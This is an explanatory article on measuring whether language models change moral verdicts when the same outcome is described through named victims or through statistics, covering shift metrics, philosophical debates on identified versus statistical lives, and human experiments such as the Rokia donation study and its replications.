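# Testing language models for shifts in moral verdicts between concrete and abstract descriptions

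## What concrete and abstract descriptions are, and how a shift is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions such as who was at fault in a quarrel, how much to give to a charity, or whether a benefit justifies a risk. The person asking can describe the people affected in two broad ways. A *concrete description* presents particular people or events, with details such as names, ages or visible suffering. An *abstract description* presents the same kind of outcome as a total, a rate, a category or a general rule. Psychologists have long compared how people respond to the two, and researchers now run similar comparisons on language models.

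Take a factory whose emissions killed twelve people last year in a town of 400,000. One could put the case to a model like this:

> Last year, emissions from a factory killed twelve of the 400,000 people in the town around it. Rosa Marin, 71, could no longer walk from her bed to the window. Daniel Osei, 9, died of an asthma attack on the way to hospital. (The other ten are described in the same way.) Should the regulator close the factory?

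Or like this:

> Last year, emissions from a factory caused three extra deaths per 100,000 residents in the surrounding town of 400,000 people. Should the regulator close the factory?

Three deaths per 100,000 people in a town of 400,000 is twelve deaths, so both descriptions give the same death toll. The model's answer is its *verdict*, which in other tests may be a rating or an amount of money. Two descriptions of the same outcome form a *matched pair* if they agree on every fact relevant to the verdict.

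The factory texts are not yet fully matched. Only the twelve-people text includes the fact that one of the dead was nine, which matters to a regulator who counts lost years of life. Its list of names also implies that someone traced each death to the factory, whereas an excess in a death rate usually leaves open which deaths the factory caused. A tester can fix both problems by adding to the rate text that the dead were between 9 and 83 years old, their average age, and that doctors established the cause in every case. Each addition, however, makes the rate text a little less abstract.

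### How two descriptions can differ

"Concrete against abstract" covers several differences, and a tester can vary most of them separately. The table does so for the factory.

| Difference | More concrete | More abstract | What may change with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named or unnamed | "Daniel Osei died." | "A resident died." | The victim's sex and likely family origin |
| One person or many | "Daniel died, as did eleven others." | "Twelve residents died." | Which victim the reader takes as typical |
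| Count or rate | "Twelve residents died." | "Three residents per 100,000 died." | The group with which the reader compares the deaths |
| Vivid or plain | "Daniel fought for breath for two hours and died." | "Daniel died of asthma." | How much he suffered |
| Particular case or general rule | "Should the regulator close this factory?" | "Should regulators close every factory with this death rate?" | How many cases the answer settles |

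The last column causes most of the problems. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) points out that even a name gives information, so people may feel for someone with that name, age or sex, and not for an identified person as such. To avoid this, its experiments varied only whether the recipient had already been chosen. A letter for the housing charity Habitat for Humanity described four families without naming them. Some donors read that the charity had already chosen the family who would get the house, and others read that it would choose later. No donor learned which family it was. In a laboratory version, players drew the number of the person who would receive their money either before or after deciding how much to give. In both experiments, the two groups knew equally little about the recipient.

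Most tests add information more freely. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave language models six increasingly detailed descriptions. The first is "a child", the next four add an age, a sex, a name and a home town one at a time, and the last is a full life story. Raiyan concedes that a model may respond to "7-year-old" and "girl" because they suggest vulnerability, regardless of how identifiable they make the child.

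Counts and rates raise a different problem, which is the choice of denominator. *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997), a study of the tendency to give more help to a particular described person than to people presented as a statistic, uses the example of plane crashes. If 120 people are likely to die in crashes this year, they are 120 out of the millions who fly, but once a plane has crashed with 120 on board, they are 120 out of 120. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) makes the same point with ten deaths in a community of 200, which cause far more concern than ten deaths spread over a large population. Jenni and Loewenstein add that one can pick a reference group of almost any size for almost any hazard. If all twelve of the factory's victims lived among the 300 people on the street beside it, then "4% of the street" and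 "three per 100,000 in the town" are both correct, and both are abstract. So two rates can lead to different verdicts even though neither describes a particular person.

Vivid detail can also add facts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) starts from a dilemma in which a gang has kidnapped hostages who can be saved only by killing the gang's leader. The emotional version includes a recording of the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help". The deaths at stake and the two available actions stay the same, but the reader learns that the hostages were suffering and that they were alive when the recording was made.

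The move from a case to a rule differs from the other moves because a rule is not a redescription of a case. Someone can, without contradiction, support closing this factory but not every factory with the same death rate, because they may be thinking of a factory that supplies hospitals or one that will install filters next month.

Many pairs in use differ in several of these ways at once. Raiyan's main pair, adapted from Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, sets Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, against a paragraph of figures on food shortages in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. The two texts differ in whether they name a victim, how many people they describe and which countries those people live in. Only the Rokia text includes an assurance that the gift will go to her and improve her life, so a donor who cares only about whether money works could prefer her for that reason alone.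 Jenni and Loewenstein warned of this kind of confounding in 1997. They noted that identified victims tend to be more vivid, more certain to die without help, and a larger share of their reference group, and that people usually judge their case after the accident, not before it.

### From answers to a number

A language model produces text by sampling each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution. The same question can therefore get "close it" on one run and "keep it open" on the next, so it makes more sense to record how often a model gives each verdict than a single answer.

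For any such record, it matters whether the model is a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and whether it writes out reasoning before it answers, because a shift found in one set-up may not appear in another. A *base model* has been trained only to predict text. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and please raters, for instance by having people rank its answers and adjusting it towards the kind they rank highly, which produces an *instruction-tuned model*. Reasoning written out before an answer is called a *chain of thought*, and a tester can request it with a phrase such as "think step by step".

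The *description shift* is the verdict under the concrete description minus the verdict under the abstract one. For a yes-or-no question:

shift = P(verdict | concrete description) − P(verdict | abstract description)

Suppose a model answers "close the factory" with probability 0.80 after the twelve-people text and 0.62 after the rate text. The shift is 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points. If the tester had counted "keep it open" instead, the shift would have been 0.20 − 0.38 = −0.18, so the tester has to choose beforehand which verdict to count.

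Sauter and Schirmer use a difference of this form. In each of their dilemmas, one of two actions breaks a moral rule, and they subtract the probability that the model chooses that action in the original dilemma from the probability that it does so in the altered one. To account for models' sensitivity to question form and option order, they present each dilemma in three question forms, with the actions in both orders, ten times each. They estimate the probability for each description by averaging the sixty answers.

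If the sixty answers to each description are independent, the difference between 0.80 and 0.62 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.34, so one pair of texts shows little more than the direction of the shift. Studies get more precise results by averaging over many pairs, but the average can hide shifts in opposite directions. If half the cases shift by 0.18 and the other half by −0.18, the average is zero.

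Refusals can also produce a shift. When a model gives no valid answer to a dilemma in one of the question forms, Sauter and Schirmer enter 0.5 for that form. For example, a model might answer "close it" with probability 0.80 in all three forms after the rate text, but refuse one form after the twelve-people text and answer the other two as before. Its average would then drop from 0.80 to (0.80 + 0.80 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.70, a shift of −0.10, even though the probability was 0.80 in every form it answered.

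A shift of 0.18 should also be compared with the effect of ordinary rewording, since any rewording may change a model's answers a little. Suppose the tester writes two paraphrases of each text at the same level of abstraction and finds that their probabilities differ by 0.06 on average, ignoring direction. The description shift is then three times as large as the usual difference between paraphrases. Even that 0.06 may be due entirely to chance, because with sixty answers per text, the estimates for two texts with the same true probability of 0.80 would typically differ by about that much.

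For this reason, a careful test also repeats the identical text. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) did this in *JudgeSense* with models that grade other models' output. They gave each item to the same judge four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. They subtracted the judge's agreement with itself from its agreement across the two wordings, and did not interpret the result where self-agreement was below 0.90. If a judge often gives different answers to identical text, rewording can't reduce its agreement much further, so it would seem less sensitive to wording than it is.

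Their paraphrases are very unlikely to change the meaning. "Is this statement factually correct?" becomes "Is the following statement accurate?", and the statement itself stays exactly the same. A moral test has to reword the description itself, where a small edit can change the meaning. "The manager replaced the filter before the inspection" and "the manager removed the filter before the inspection" differ by one word, but a model should not judge them alike. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports experiments with edits of this kind, which change a scenario's meaning while keeping most of its words.

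Some studies count flips, cases where the more likely verdict changes. A drop in the probability of "close it" from 0.52 to 0.48 counts as a flip, but a larger drop from 0.80 to 0.62 does not, because "close it" is still the more likely verdict. Flip counts therefore depend heavily on how many cases start near 0.5. Sauter and Schirmer report the share of such cases separately.

For ratings and amounts of money, the shift is a difference between two averages. Researchers often report it as *Cohen's d*, the difference divided by the pooled standard deviation, which combines the spread of answers within the two groups:

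d = (mean₁ − mean₂) / s, where s² = [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²] / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations, in each group. If a model gives an average of $4.00 to a described child and $3.50 to a statistic, with a standard deviation of $1.00 in both groups, d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels were developed for human subjects, whose answers vary a good deal. If a model's answers are almost identical, with a standard deviation of $0.10, the same $0.50 difference gives a d of 5. If the model gives the maximum every time, the standard deviation is zero and d is undefined, as Raiyan found with two models. The dollar amounts are therefore worth reading alongside any d.

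### Four kinds of consistency

A model shows *description invariance* if it gives the same verdict on both members of a matched pair. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) describes a related test of an earlier step in moral judgment. It checks whether a model identifies the same moral features of a case after morally irrelevant changes.

*Paraphrase stability* is a weaker requirement, that the verdict stay the same when the wording changes but the level of abstraction does not. A model that says "close it" with probability 0.80 after every wording of the twelve-people text and 0.62 after every wording of the rate text is perfectly stable under paraphrase, yet it shifts by 0.18 between descriptions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, found that small surface edits to accounts of personal conflicts flipped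 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as the models' disagreement with themselves would produce, while retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%. Changing the point of view is not the same as changing the level of abstraction, but the result shows that verdicts can be stable under light editing and still change when the same events are described differently. Stable verdicts can also be wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a judge that is wrong on every item, in the same way under both wordings, gets a perfect score on their measure.

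*Scope sensitivity* means responding to how many people are affected, in the right direction and by a defensible amount. A model that would close the factory with probability 0.70 after either text, and still with probability 0.70 if the emissions had killed 1,200 people instead of twelve, has description invariance but no scope sensitivity. In one of Raiyan's experiments, models gave an average of $3.60 to one fully described child and $3.59 to a group of eight. A model can also have scope sensitivity without description invariance. As the deaths rise from twelve to 1,200, its probability of closing the factory might go from 0.80 to 0.97 after the concrete text and from 0.62 to 0.85 after the abstract one.

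The remaining kind, *principle-case agreement*, means judging particular cases as one's stated general principles require. Suppose a model endorses closing any factory that causes more than two deaths per 100,000 residents a year, then votes to keep this one open after both texts. Its verdicts match each other but break its rule. Another model might endorse the principle that known victims have a stronger claim than statistical ones. It could vote to close the factory after reading about the twelve people and to keep it open after reading the rate, and both verdicts would agree with its principle. Under that principle, the two texts are not a matched pair, because they differ in whether anyone can say who died.

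## When a change of description should change a moral verdict

Whether two descriptions form a matched pair depends on which facts are relevant to the verdict, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think it makes no moral difference whether anyone can say who will die. Others think a particular person who is sure to die has a stronger claim to help than any one of many people who each face a small risk. So a shift in a model's verdict between two such descriptions may be a mistake or an application of a theory that philosophers defend.

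### The case for invariance

Two descriptions should get the same verdict if they agree on every fact that bears on what someone ought to do, such as how many people would die and what it would cost to prevent their deaths. Those facts are the reasons for choosing one option over another, so when they are the same, only the wording is left to justify a different verdict.

The standard demonstration that people do this comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), they told people to expect 600 deaths from a disease and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under one, 400 people would die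 for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% preferred the gamble.

These answers violate invariance, the principle that preferences should stay the same across different descriptions of a problem. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) regard invariance as "normatively essential but descriptively invalid", because people follow it when they can easily see that it applies but often violate it when they can't.

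Even this pair may not be perfectly matched. A reader might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. Stating both figures in both versions would remove the ambiguity.

Invariance also has a practical advantage, because whoever writes the description can influence the verdict if it depends on the wording. In the earlier example, the factory owner would send the regulator a death rate and the residents would send the names, each to sway the decision.

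Someone who always closes the factory after reading names, and always keeps it open after reading a rate, is being arbitrary, because no fact about the factory explains the pattern. The argument does not establish which verdict is right, or even that either is wrong on its own, since the reasons for and against closing the factory might be evenly balanced.

### Known victims and statistical ones

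In a 1968 passage quoted by Żuradzki (2018) in *The normative significance of identifiability*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted known victims with statistical ones. He wrote that if a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, strangers will send large numbers of small donations. If the newspapers report that Massachusetts hospitals will deteriorate without a sales tax, causing "a barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths", few people will donate.

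Schelling did not think this was simply a mistake. According to the economist Robert Frank, in a passage quoted on Econlib, Schelling observed that communities spend millions to free someone trapped in a mine but refuse to spend $200,000 on a guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. He denied that this was economically irrational. The community is buying different things, because abandoning a known victim in distress is different from running a small risk of a car crash.

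That shows the preference can be coherent, but not that it is right, since a community can value things it shouldn't. One argument for the preference is that a community owes its members solidarity, and that leaving someone to die in plain sight damages that solidarity. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, finds this more promising than an appeal to the claims of individuals, but concedes that it has limited relevance to the allocation of health care.

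Schelling's two cases are also poorly matched. The girl gains a few months, whereas a hospital patient might lose decades, and Schelling doesn't say how many patients would die.

*Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (Cohen, Daniels and Eyal, 2015) collects work by philosophers and other scholars on cases in which the stakes are closer. It describes a greater inclination to help people "identified as those at high risk of great harm" than people who will suffer similar harm but have not yet been identified. AIDS policy in Africa is one example. Żuradzki reports that Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler favoured spending limited money on prevention, which saves more lives than treatment, because statistical lives are "just as real". Johann Frick replied that fairness to people who are already sick can justify treating them even if fewer people survive overall.

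"Statistical" can mean several things. A decision-maker may not know who will die but find out later. There may also be a particular person whom nobody will ever be able to identify. A third possibility, which Żuradzki argues is plausible after a mass vaccination, is that there is no fact about which people would have died without it. Żuradzki uses "statistical" only for this third case, and knows of no experiment that separates it from the other two.

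### One certain death or a thousand small risks

Suppose a mine operator can afford only one of two projects. It can free a trapped miner who will otherwise die, or it can remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of death for each of 1,000 other miners. The expected number of deaths prevented is the same:

1 × 1 = 1 and 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

Someone who cares only about expected deaths would therefore have no preference. But the number of deaths the second project could prevent depends on how the risks are related. If they are independent, the chance that none of the 1,000 would have died is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The chance of exactly one death is also about 37%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%. Suppose instead that exactly one of the 1,000 miners has a faulty breathing mask and nobody knows which. Each still faces a risk of one in a thousand, but it is certain that exactly one will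 die.

Whether these differences matter depends partly on whether one judges the choice before or after it is known who dies. Contractualists debate this the most. They follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that an action is right if one can justify it to everyone it affects. They compare people's claims one at a time and don't let many small claims together outweigh a large one. *Ex ante* contractualists measure each claim by the person's prospects before the outcome is known, so a one-in-a-thousand risk of death gives a claim a thousandth as strong as certain death. *Ex post* contractualists look at what will happen to people, so someone who dies has the same complaint whatever the odds were.

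| How one judges | Independent risks | One faulty mask, wearer unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | No preference | No preference |
| Ex ante claims | Free the trapped miner | Free the trapped miner |
| Ex post claims, allowing for their likelihood | Probably free the trapped miner, as there may be nobody else to save | A tie, with one death either way |

Frick is the best-known defender of the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains his argument before criticising it. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. The first vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one leg permanently paralysed. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death. Say full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. If one child, Ann, were the only patient, the first vaccine would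 have an expected value of 8 for her and the second 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone acting purely for her sake would choose the second. The same is true of every other child, so one could justify the second vaccine to all of them, even though about 1,000 are likely to die.

A third vaccine would be certain to fail 1,000 particular children, whose names are on a list. It is not in those children's interest, and they could reasonably object to it. So Frick would choose the second vaccine over the first, but the first over the third, although the second and third have about the same death toll.

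Hare (2016), in *Should We Wish Well to All?*, reasons similarly from individuals to groups. It is fine to act in one person's expected interests, and many such actions together can make up an action towards a group, so Hare concludes that one should do whatever is in each person's expected interests. This supports the second vaccine, but it can't settle the mine case, where every option the operator has is worse for somebody.

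Frick needs a further step for that. In his version, the money could free a miner called Jones or cut the risk of death for 100 others from 3% to 1%, saving two of them in expectation. If the choice were between Jones and just one of the others, freeing Jones would plainly be right. Adding 99 more people with the same small claim doesn't strengthen anyone's claim, and contractualists don't add claims together. So Frick concludes that the rescuers should free Jones, even though this leads to one more death in expectation.

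Rüger replies with a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. One box has weak glass, and a shot at it would kill the person inside. The other 25 have strong glass, and a shot at any of them would permanently disfigure the person inside, leaving them with a well-being of 9.5 out of 10. You must choose whether the villain shoots once at the weak box or once at each of the strong ones. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would save her, because her complaint is much stronger than anyone else's. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Their expected well-being is 25/26 × 10 = 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box, and 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 = 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore implies that you should let him kill whoever is in the weak box.

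Rüger finds this hard to accept, since making the glass opaque doesn't change what will happen to anyone. The same people are in the same boxes and only the decision-maker's knowledge varies, which is very close to a pure change of description. The two versions are therefore a matched pair for Rüger, but not for Frick.

Żuradzki raises a related objection to Frick, who treats people as identified if a cheap and simple test could reveal who they are, but not if the test would be extremely costly. On Frick's view, a fall in the price of a test could change whom an official ought to save. Żuradzki also doubts that a name or an ID number gives an official any reason to save fewer people.

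Some arguments for favouring the known victim do not rely on ex ante claims. Zameska argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that only actual people can supply the reasons contractualists care about, so the complaint of someone who definitely exists takes priority over a complaint that may turn out to belong to nobody. This distinguishes the trapped miner from the 1,000 people with independent risks, because there is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 would die. The argument seems to give less support for favouring the known victim in the faulty-mask case, where somebody is certain to die.

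Norman Daniels instead appeals to fairness. At the moment of choice, the trapped miner is far worse off than anyone else because all of the risk falls on one person. Stefánsson, in *Identified Person "Bias" as Decreasing Marginal Value of Chances*, interprets Daniels as using this concentration of risk only to break ties, so that one extra expected life on the other side would outweigh it. Stefánsson's own proposal is stronger. He argues that an increase in someone's chance of survival usually matters more the lower the chance was to begin with, much as many people think an extra unit of welfare matters more when it goes to someone who has little.

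Suppose the moral value of a survival chance is its square root. Raising the trapped miner's chance from 0 to 1 adds 1 unit of value. Raising another miner's chance from 0.999 to 1 adds about 0.0005, so doing this for all 1,000 adds about 0.5. Freeing the trapped miner is then twice as good, and the two options would be equally good with about 2,000 other miners. The square root is only an illustration, and Stefánsson allows that the value of additional chances may start to rise again when someone is very close to certain survival. People with a 99.9% chance may well be in that range, so his theory could give a different answer here.

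The proposal also has consequences that have little to do with favouring known victims. Suppose a million people will die unless someone intervenes, and the only options are to save one particular person or to give each of the others a one-in-a-million chance of survival. Under the square-root rule, saving the one person is worth 1 unit and spreading the chances is worth about 1,000. Stefánsson accepts that his view favours spreading the chances in such cases. He also accepts some moral reason to redistribute danger without reducing it, even at a sacrifice. In an example from Nir Eyal, someone in a British city under air attack notices that a lit streetlamp has made one house an easy target. If turning it off only sends the bombs to some other house, the expected number of deaths stays the same, but Stefánsson thinks there is still some moral reason to do it. He admits that many people will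 find this counterintuitive.

These theories allow at most a limited preference for the known victim. When Frick imagines 1,000 other miners instead of 100, with twenty expected deaths among them, he concedes that his contractualism "goes too far" and counts the greater loss of life as a separate reason. Rüger objects that an opponent could defend the ex post view in the same way. In Stefánsson's even more lopsided case, leaving one miner trapped would reduce the risk for ten million others by ten percentage points each. This would save a million people in expectation, and he thinks one should clearly leave the miner trapped. So a theory that justifies a shift of one size may not justify a larger one.

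### Whether the numbers should count

All of this assumes that it matters how many people die. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies this. In his example, six people need a drug. David needs the whole supply, and the other five need only a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five. Taurek would flip a coin to give each of the six a 50% chance, and he would do the same with fifty people in place of the five.

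Taurek argues that if the drug belonged to David, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Taurek thinks that another owner could then also give it to David, unless they had a special obligation to the other five. He also objects to adding up deaths across people. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than one, he can ask "Worse for whom?" None of the five loses more than David would, and nobody suffers all five deaths. Taurek says he would save five valuable objects rather than one because each has a certain value to him, but he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person.

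Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, answers both arguments. David may keep the drug because his own life is at stake, but a stranger who would lose nothing has no such excuse. Most people think someone may save their own arm rather than a stranger's life, but it doesn't follow that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life. On adding up losses, Parfit points out that everyone understands how fifty headaches could be worse for one person than a single migraine. Fifty similar headaches in fifty people involve about as much suffering, even if no one feels all of it. He argues that saving the larger group already gives each person equal weight ("Each counts for one. That is why more count for more"). He sees some value in also giving everyone an equal chance, but not enough to outweigh four additional lives.

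Parfit's reply to the first argument seems decisive, since Taurek never explains why the permission to favour oneself should extend to strangers. The second argument is harder to settle, because someone could grant that Parfit shows a sum of suffering makes sense and still deny that a larger sum gives a stronger reason to act. But that denial is very hard to accept, since it means flipping a coin between saving one life and saving fifty, and most ethicists side with Parfit.

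One can also accept that numbers count without accepting that enough small harms can always outweigh a large one. Parfit leaves room for the view that one person's agony takes priority over any number of much smaller pains, while a million people should still come before one when the harms are equal. Whether a total should change a verdict may therefore depend on the kind of harm being added up. Twelve deaths should normally weigh more than one, but it is much less clear that any number of coughs should weigh more than a death.

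Taurek's view also gives little reason to change the verdict when the description changes. He would let someone save David because they know and like him, but reading a stranger's name and age does not make that stranger a friend. If all six are strangers, he would flip the coin whether or not he knew their names.

### Which verdict to trust

If someone would close the factory after reading the names but not after reading the rate, and both texts give the same facts, at least one of the verdicts needs to change. The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene have argued that we should distrust some intuitions that vivid cases produce. Żuradzki cites Greene for the view that favouring identified people has no rational basis, because it comes from an automatic emotional response to people who are "up-close and personal". Singer has used findings like Greene's to question the widespread reluctance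 to push a man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley.

Singer's most famous argument, however, relies on a vivid case. In a 1972 essay, he imagined walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that one should wade in, even if it ruins one's clothes, and Singer argued that people dying of hunger far away have a similar claim to help. He keeps the strong reaction to the child and concludes that the weak reaction to the distant people has to change.

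So an intuition's emotional origin can't settle much on its own. Every moral judgment has some psychological cause, including a calm judgment about a death rate. A cause discredits a judgment only if it responds to something morally irrelevant, and Frick and his critics disagree about whether distance or identifiability is irrelevant. Anyone who has shown that it is can object to the shift without appealing to psychology, but that doesn't establish whether the person reacted too strongly to the named victims or too weakly to the total.

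The opposite argument is that details can show morally relevant facts that a total leaves out. The philosopher Michael Slote goes furthest. He bases ethics on empathy and holds that we are justified in spending more on present, identifiable people because we empathize with them more. Stefánsson objects that people naturally feel more for those they love, and that there may be some unlucky people with whom nobody empathizes. A policy that follows empathy is hard to reconcile with the idea that all lives have equal worth.

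A more modest version treats detail as evidence. Someone who reads that a boy fought for breath for two hours learns how bad a death from asthma can be, which "one asthma death" does not convey. That seems right, but it doesn't justify favouring the boy. If asthma deaths are often like this, the reader should take all of them more seriously, including those reported only as a rate.

Some concrete descriptions also add no evidence about the victim. In the experiments by Small and Loewenstein, donors never learned who the chosen family was, so a preference for helping a family already chosen can't come from a better understanding of its situation. Details can mislead when they cover only one of the options, as when a text describes the dead but not the families who would lose their income if the factory closed.

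A fair check is to ask someone for the abstract verdict again after they have read the details. If they now judge the death rate differently too, and can say what they learned, the details probably gave them relevant information. If they return to their old verdict once the names are removed, the names themselves were probably influencing their judgment.

### Which pairs are really matched

The theories that favour known victims concern people who can still be saved. In the factory example, Rosa Marin and Daniel Osei are already dead. Closing the factory would protect future residents, whom neither text identifies. So neither Frick's comparison of claims nor Daniels's concern about concentrated risk gives a reason to close it after reading the names but not after reading the rate. If the two texts match on the ages of the dead and the evidence that the factory killed them, a shift of 18 percentage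 points is hard to defend.

A small change to the example makes a shift in verdict much easier to defend. Suppose one text says that Daniel is alive and that his doctors are certain he will die this year if the factory stays open. The other says that the factory exposes each of 1,000 children to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death this year. Both describe one expected death, but the first concentrates the risk on one identified child. A tester who counts any difference between the verdicts as an error is taking a position that Frick, Daniels and Stefánsson reject.

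A test of the name's effect alone would have to keep the risk and the knowledge fixed. One text could call the boy Daniel Osei and the other could leave him unnamed. Both could state that one nine-year-old boy is certain to die this year if the factory stays open, that his doctors know who he is, and that nobody else is in danger.

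## Experiments on people: named victims, statistics and abstract questions

Researchers testing language models for description shifts have borrowed most of their materials from experiments on people. The best-known experiment compared donations to a described child with donations to a famine described in figures. People gave much more to the child, a difference called the *identifiable victim effect*. Later, much larger experiments have mostly failed to find this effect, so a similar shift in a model may not be human-like.

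### Rokia and the famine statistics

The first of four experiments in *Sympathy and callousness* took place in a university student centre in Pennsylvania. An experimenter paid 121 people five one-dollar bills each for filling in a survey about technology, then handed them a letter inviting them to give any of the money to Save the Children. Some letters showed a photograph of Rokia, the seven-year-old from Mali, with a few lines about her. Others gave the figures on food shortages in four African countries.

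Half the participants first read a short lesson about the bias of reacting more strongly to specific people than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", whose fall into a Texas well drew over $700,000 in donations.

Without the lesson, people gave an average of $2.83 to Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. With it, they gave $1.36 and $1.26. The lesson shrank the gap from $1.66 to $0.10, almost entirely because people gave Rokia less.

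Readers may have taken "people give more to specific victims" to mean "people give too much". The second experiment tested this with 99 people. All of them read the lesson, but half read a version that said people react less strongly to statistics. Average donations in the four groups ranged from $1.00 to $1.43 and did not differ significantly.

The third experiment, with 159 people, left out the lesson. People who read only about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, and those who read only the statistics gave $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story lowered the average to $1.43. In the fourth experiment, 165 people first either solved arithmetic problems or wrote down what they felt on hearing words such as "baby". Those who then read about Rokia gave $2.34 after the feeling task and $1.19 after the arithmetic, while those who read the statistics gave about $1.50 after either task.

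The researchers conclude that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for a particular victim but does not create sympathy for a statistic. The donations fit this conclusion better than the reported feelings, because people who read about Rokia in the first experiment did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the figures. The fourth experiment also had no group without a task, so it can't show directly whether arithmetic lowered donations to Rokia or the feeling task raised them. The arithmetic probably lowered them, since untreated donors had given her $2.83 and $2.38 in the earlier experiments.

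The researchers see the bias only in the inconsistency between the two amounts. They do not say which amount was wrong, since there is no correct sum to give a hungry child. Their lesson made people more consistent, but it also reduced donations to the charity.

### One child against eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, separated two of the differences between Rokia's letter and the statistics: whether the victim is identified and how many victims there are. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a new drug. The sum needed was 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) whether there was one child or eight, and it would save all the children or none.

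The text gave no details about the children, or their age, or their age and name, or all of that with a picture. These are the average amounts, in shekels, that students said they would contribute:

| Details given | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Details about the eight children made almost no difference. For one child, the average amount rose from 47 shekels with no details to 84 with full details, but fell to 26 when people read only the child's age. Only the version with a picture differed significantly from the version with no details. The answers also varied widely. In the group that read one child's age and name, the standard deviation was 123 shekels around an average of 73.

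In a second experiment, 112 students also rated their feelings. Students again offered more to the single child with a picture than to the single child without one, 53 shekels against 36, and reported more distress over that child, 5.3 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of sympathy and compassion hardly differed. In the third experiment, 78 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to eight.

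A donor who cared only about the number of lives saved would have preferred to help the eight. But the children were young, attractive and from the students' own society, and Kogut and Ritov warn that other victims might not produce the same effect.

Giving also depends on whether people see the options separately or together. In their other paper from that year, *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, Kogut and Ritov compared people who saw one appeal, for either a single child or a group, with people who saw both. People who saw only one gave more when it was for the single child. Those who saw both gave similar amounts to each, and when they had to choose, more of them chose the group.

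### What later studies found

In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. The average correlation between identifying a victim and helping was r = 0.05. For two groups of equal size, this converts to a Cohen's d of

d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.10 / 0.999 ≈ 0.10

The effect was more reliable for single victims and for appeals with features such as a photograph of a child in poverty. By comparison, the untaught donors to Rokia in the first experiment differed from the other three groups by a d of about 0.86. That experiment had about thirty people in each group, while an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.10 requires roughly 1,570 in each.

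Even 0.10 may be too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. In 2023, Maier, Wong and Feldman re-analysed Lee and Feeley's data with a Bayesian method that tries to correct for this bias. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the corrected average was r = 0.002, and that the data were about fifteen times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The three studies with the most statistical power, one of which had 12,802 participants, had also found effects close to zero.

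*Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, on the website Replication Index, argues that the correction method can pull real effects towards zero, because it averages over models that include one with no effect. That is a good reason not to take 0.002 literally, but it does not explain why the largest individual studies, which need no such correction, also found effects near zero.

Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the first and third experiments from *Sympathy and callousness* with hypothetical donations. They found no identifiable victim effect, and the difference between descriptions explained at most 0.3% of the variation in donations. They therefore could not properly test whether a lesson removes the effect. They suggest that people may be insensitive to the number of victims rather than especially generous to one.

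Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment online with 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 of them. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much they would give. On average, they would give a single child $2.75 when they saw details and a picture, and $2.85 when they didn't. They would give a group of eight children $2.72 with details and pictures and $2.70 without. Participants felt the same distress about the single child whether or not the child was identified.

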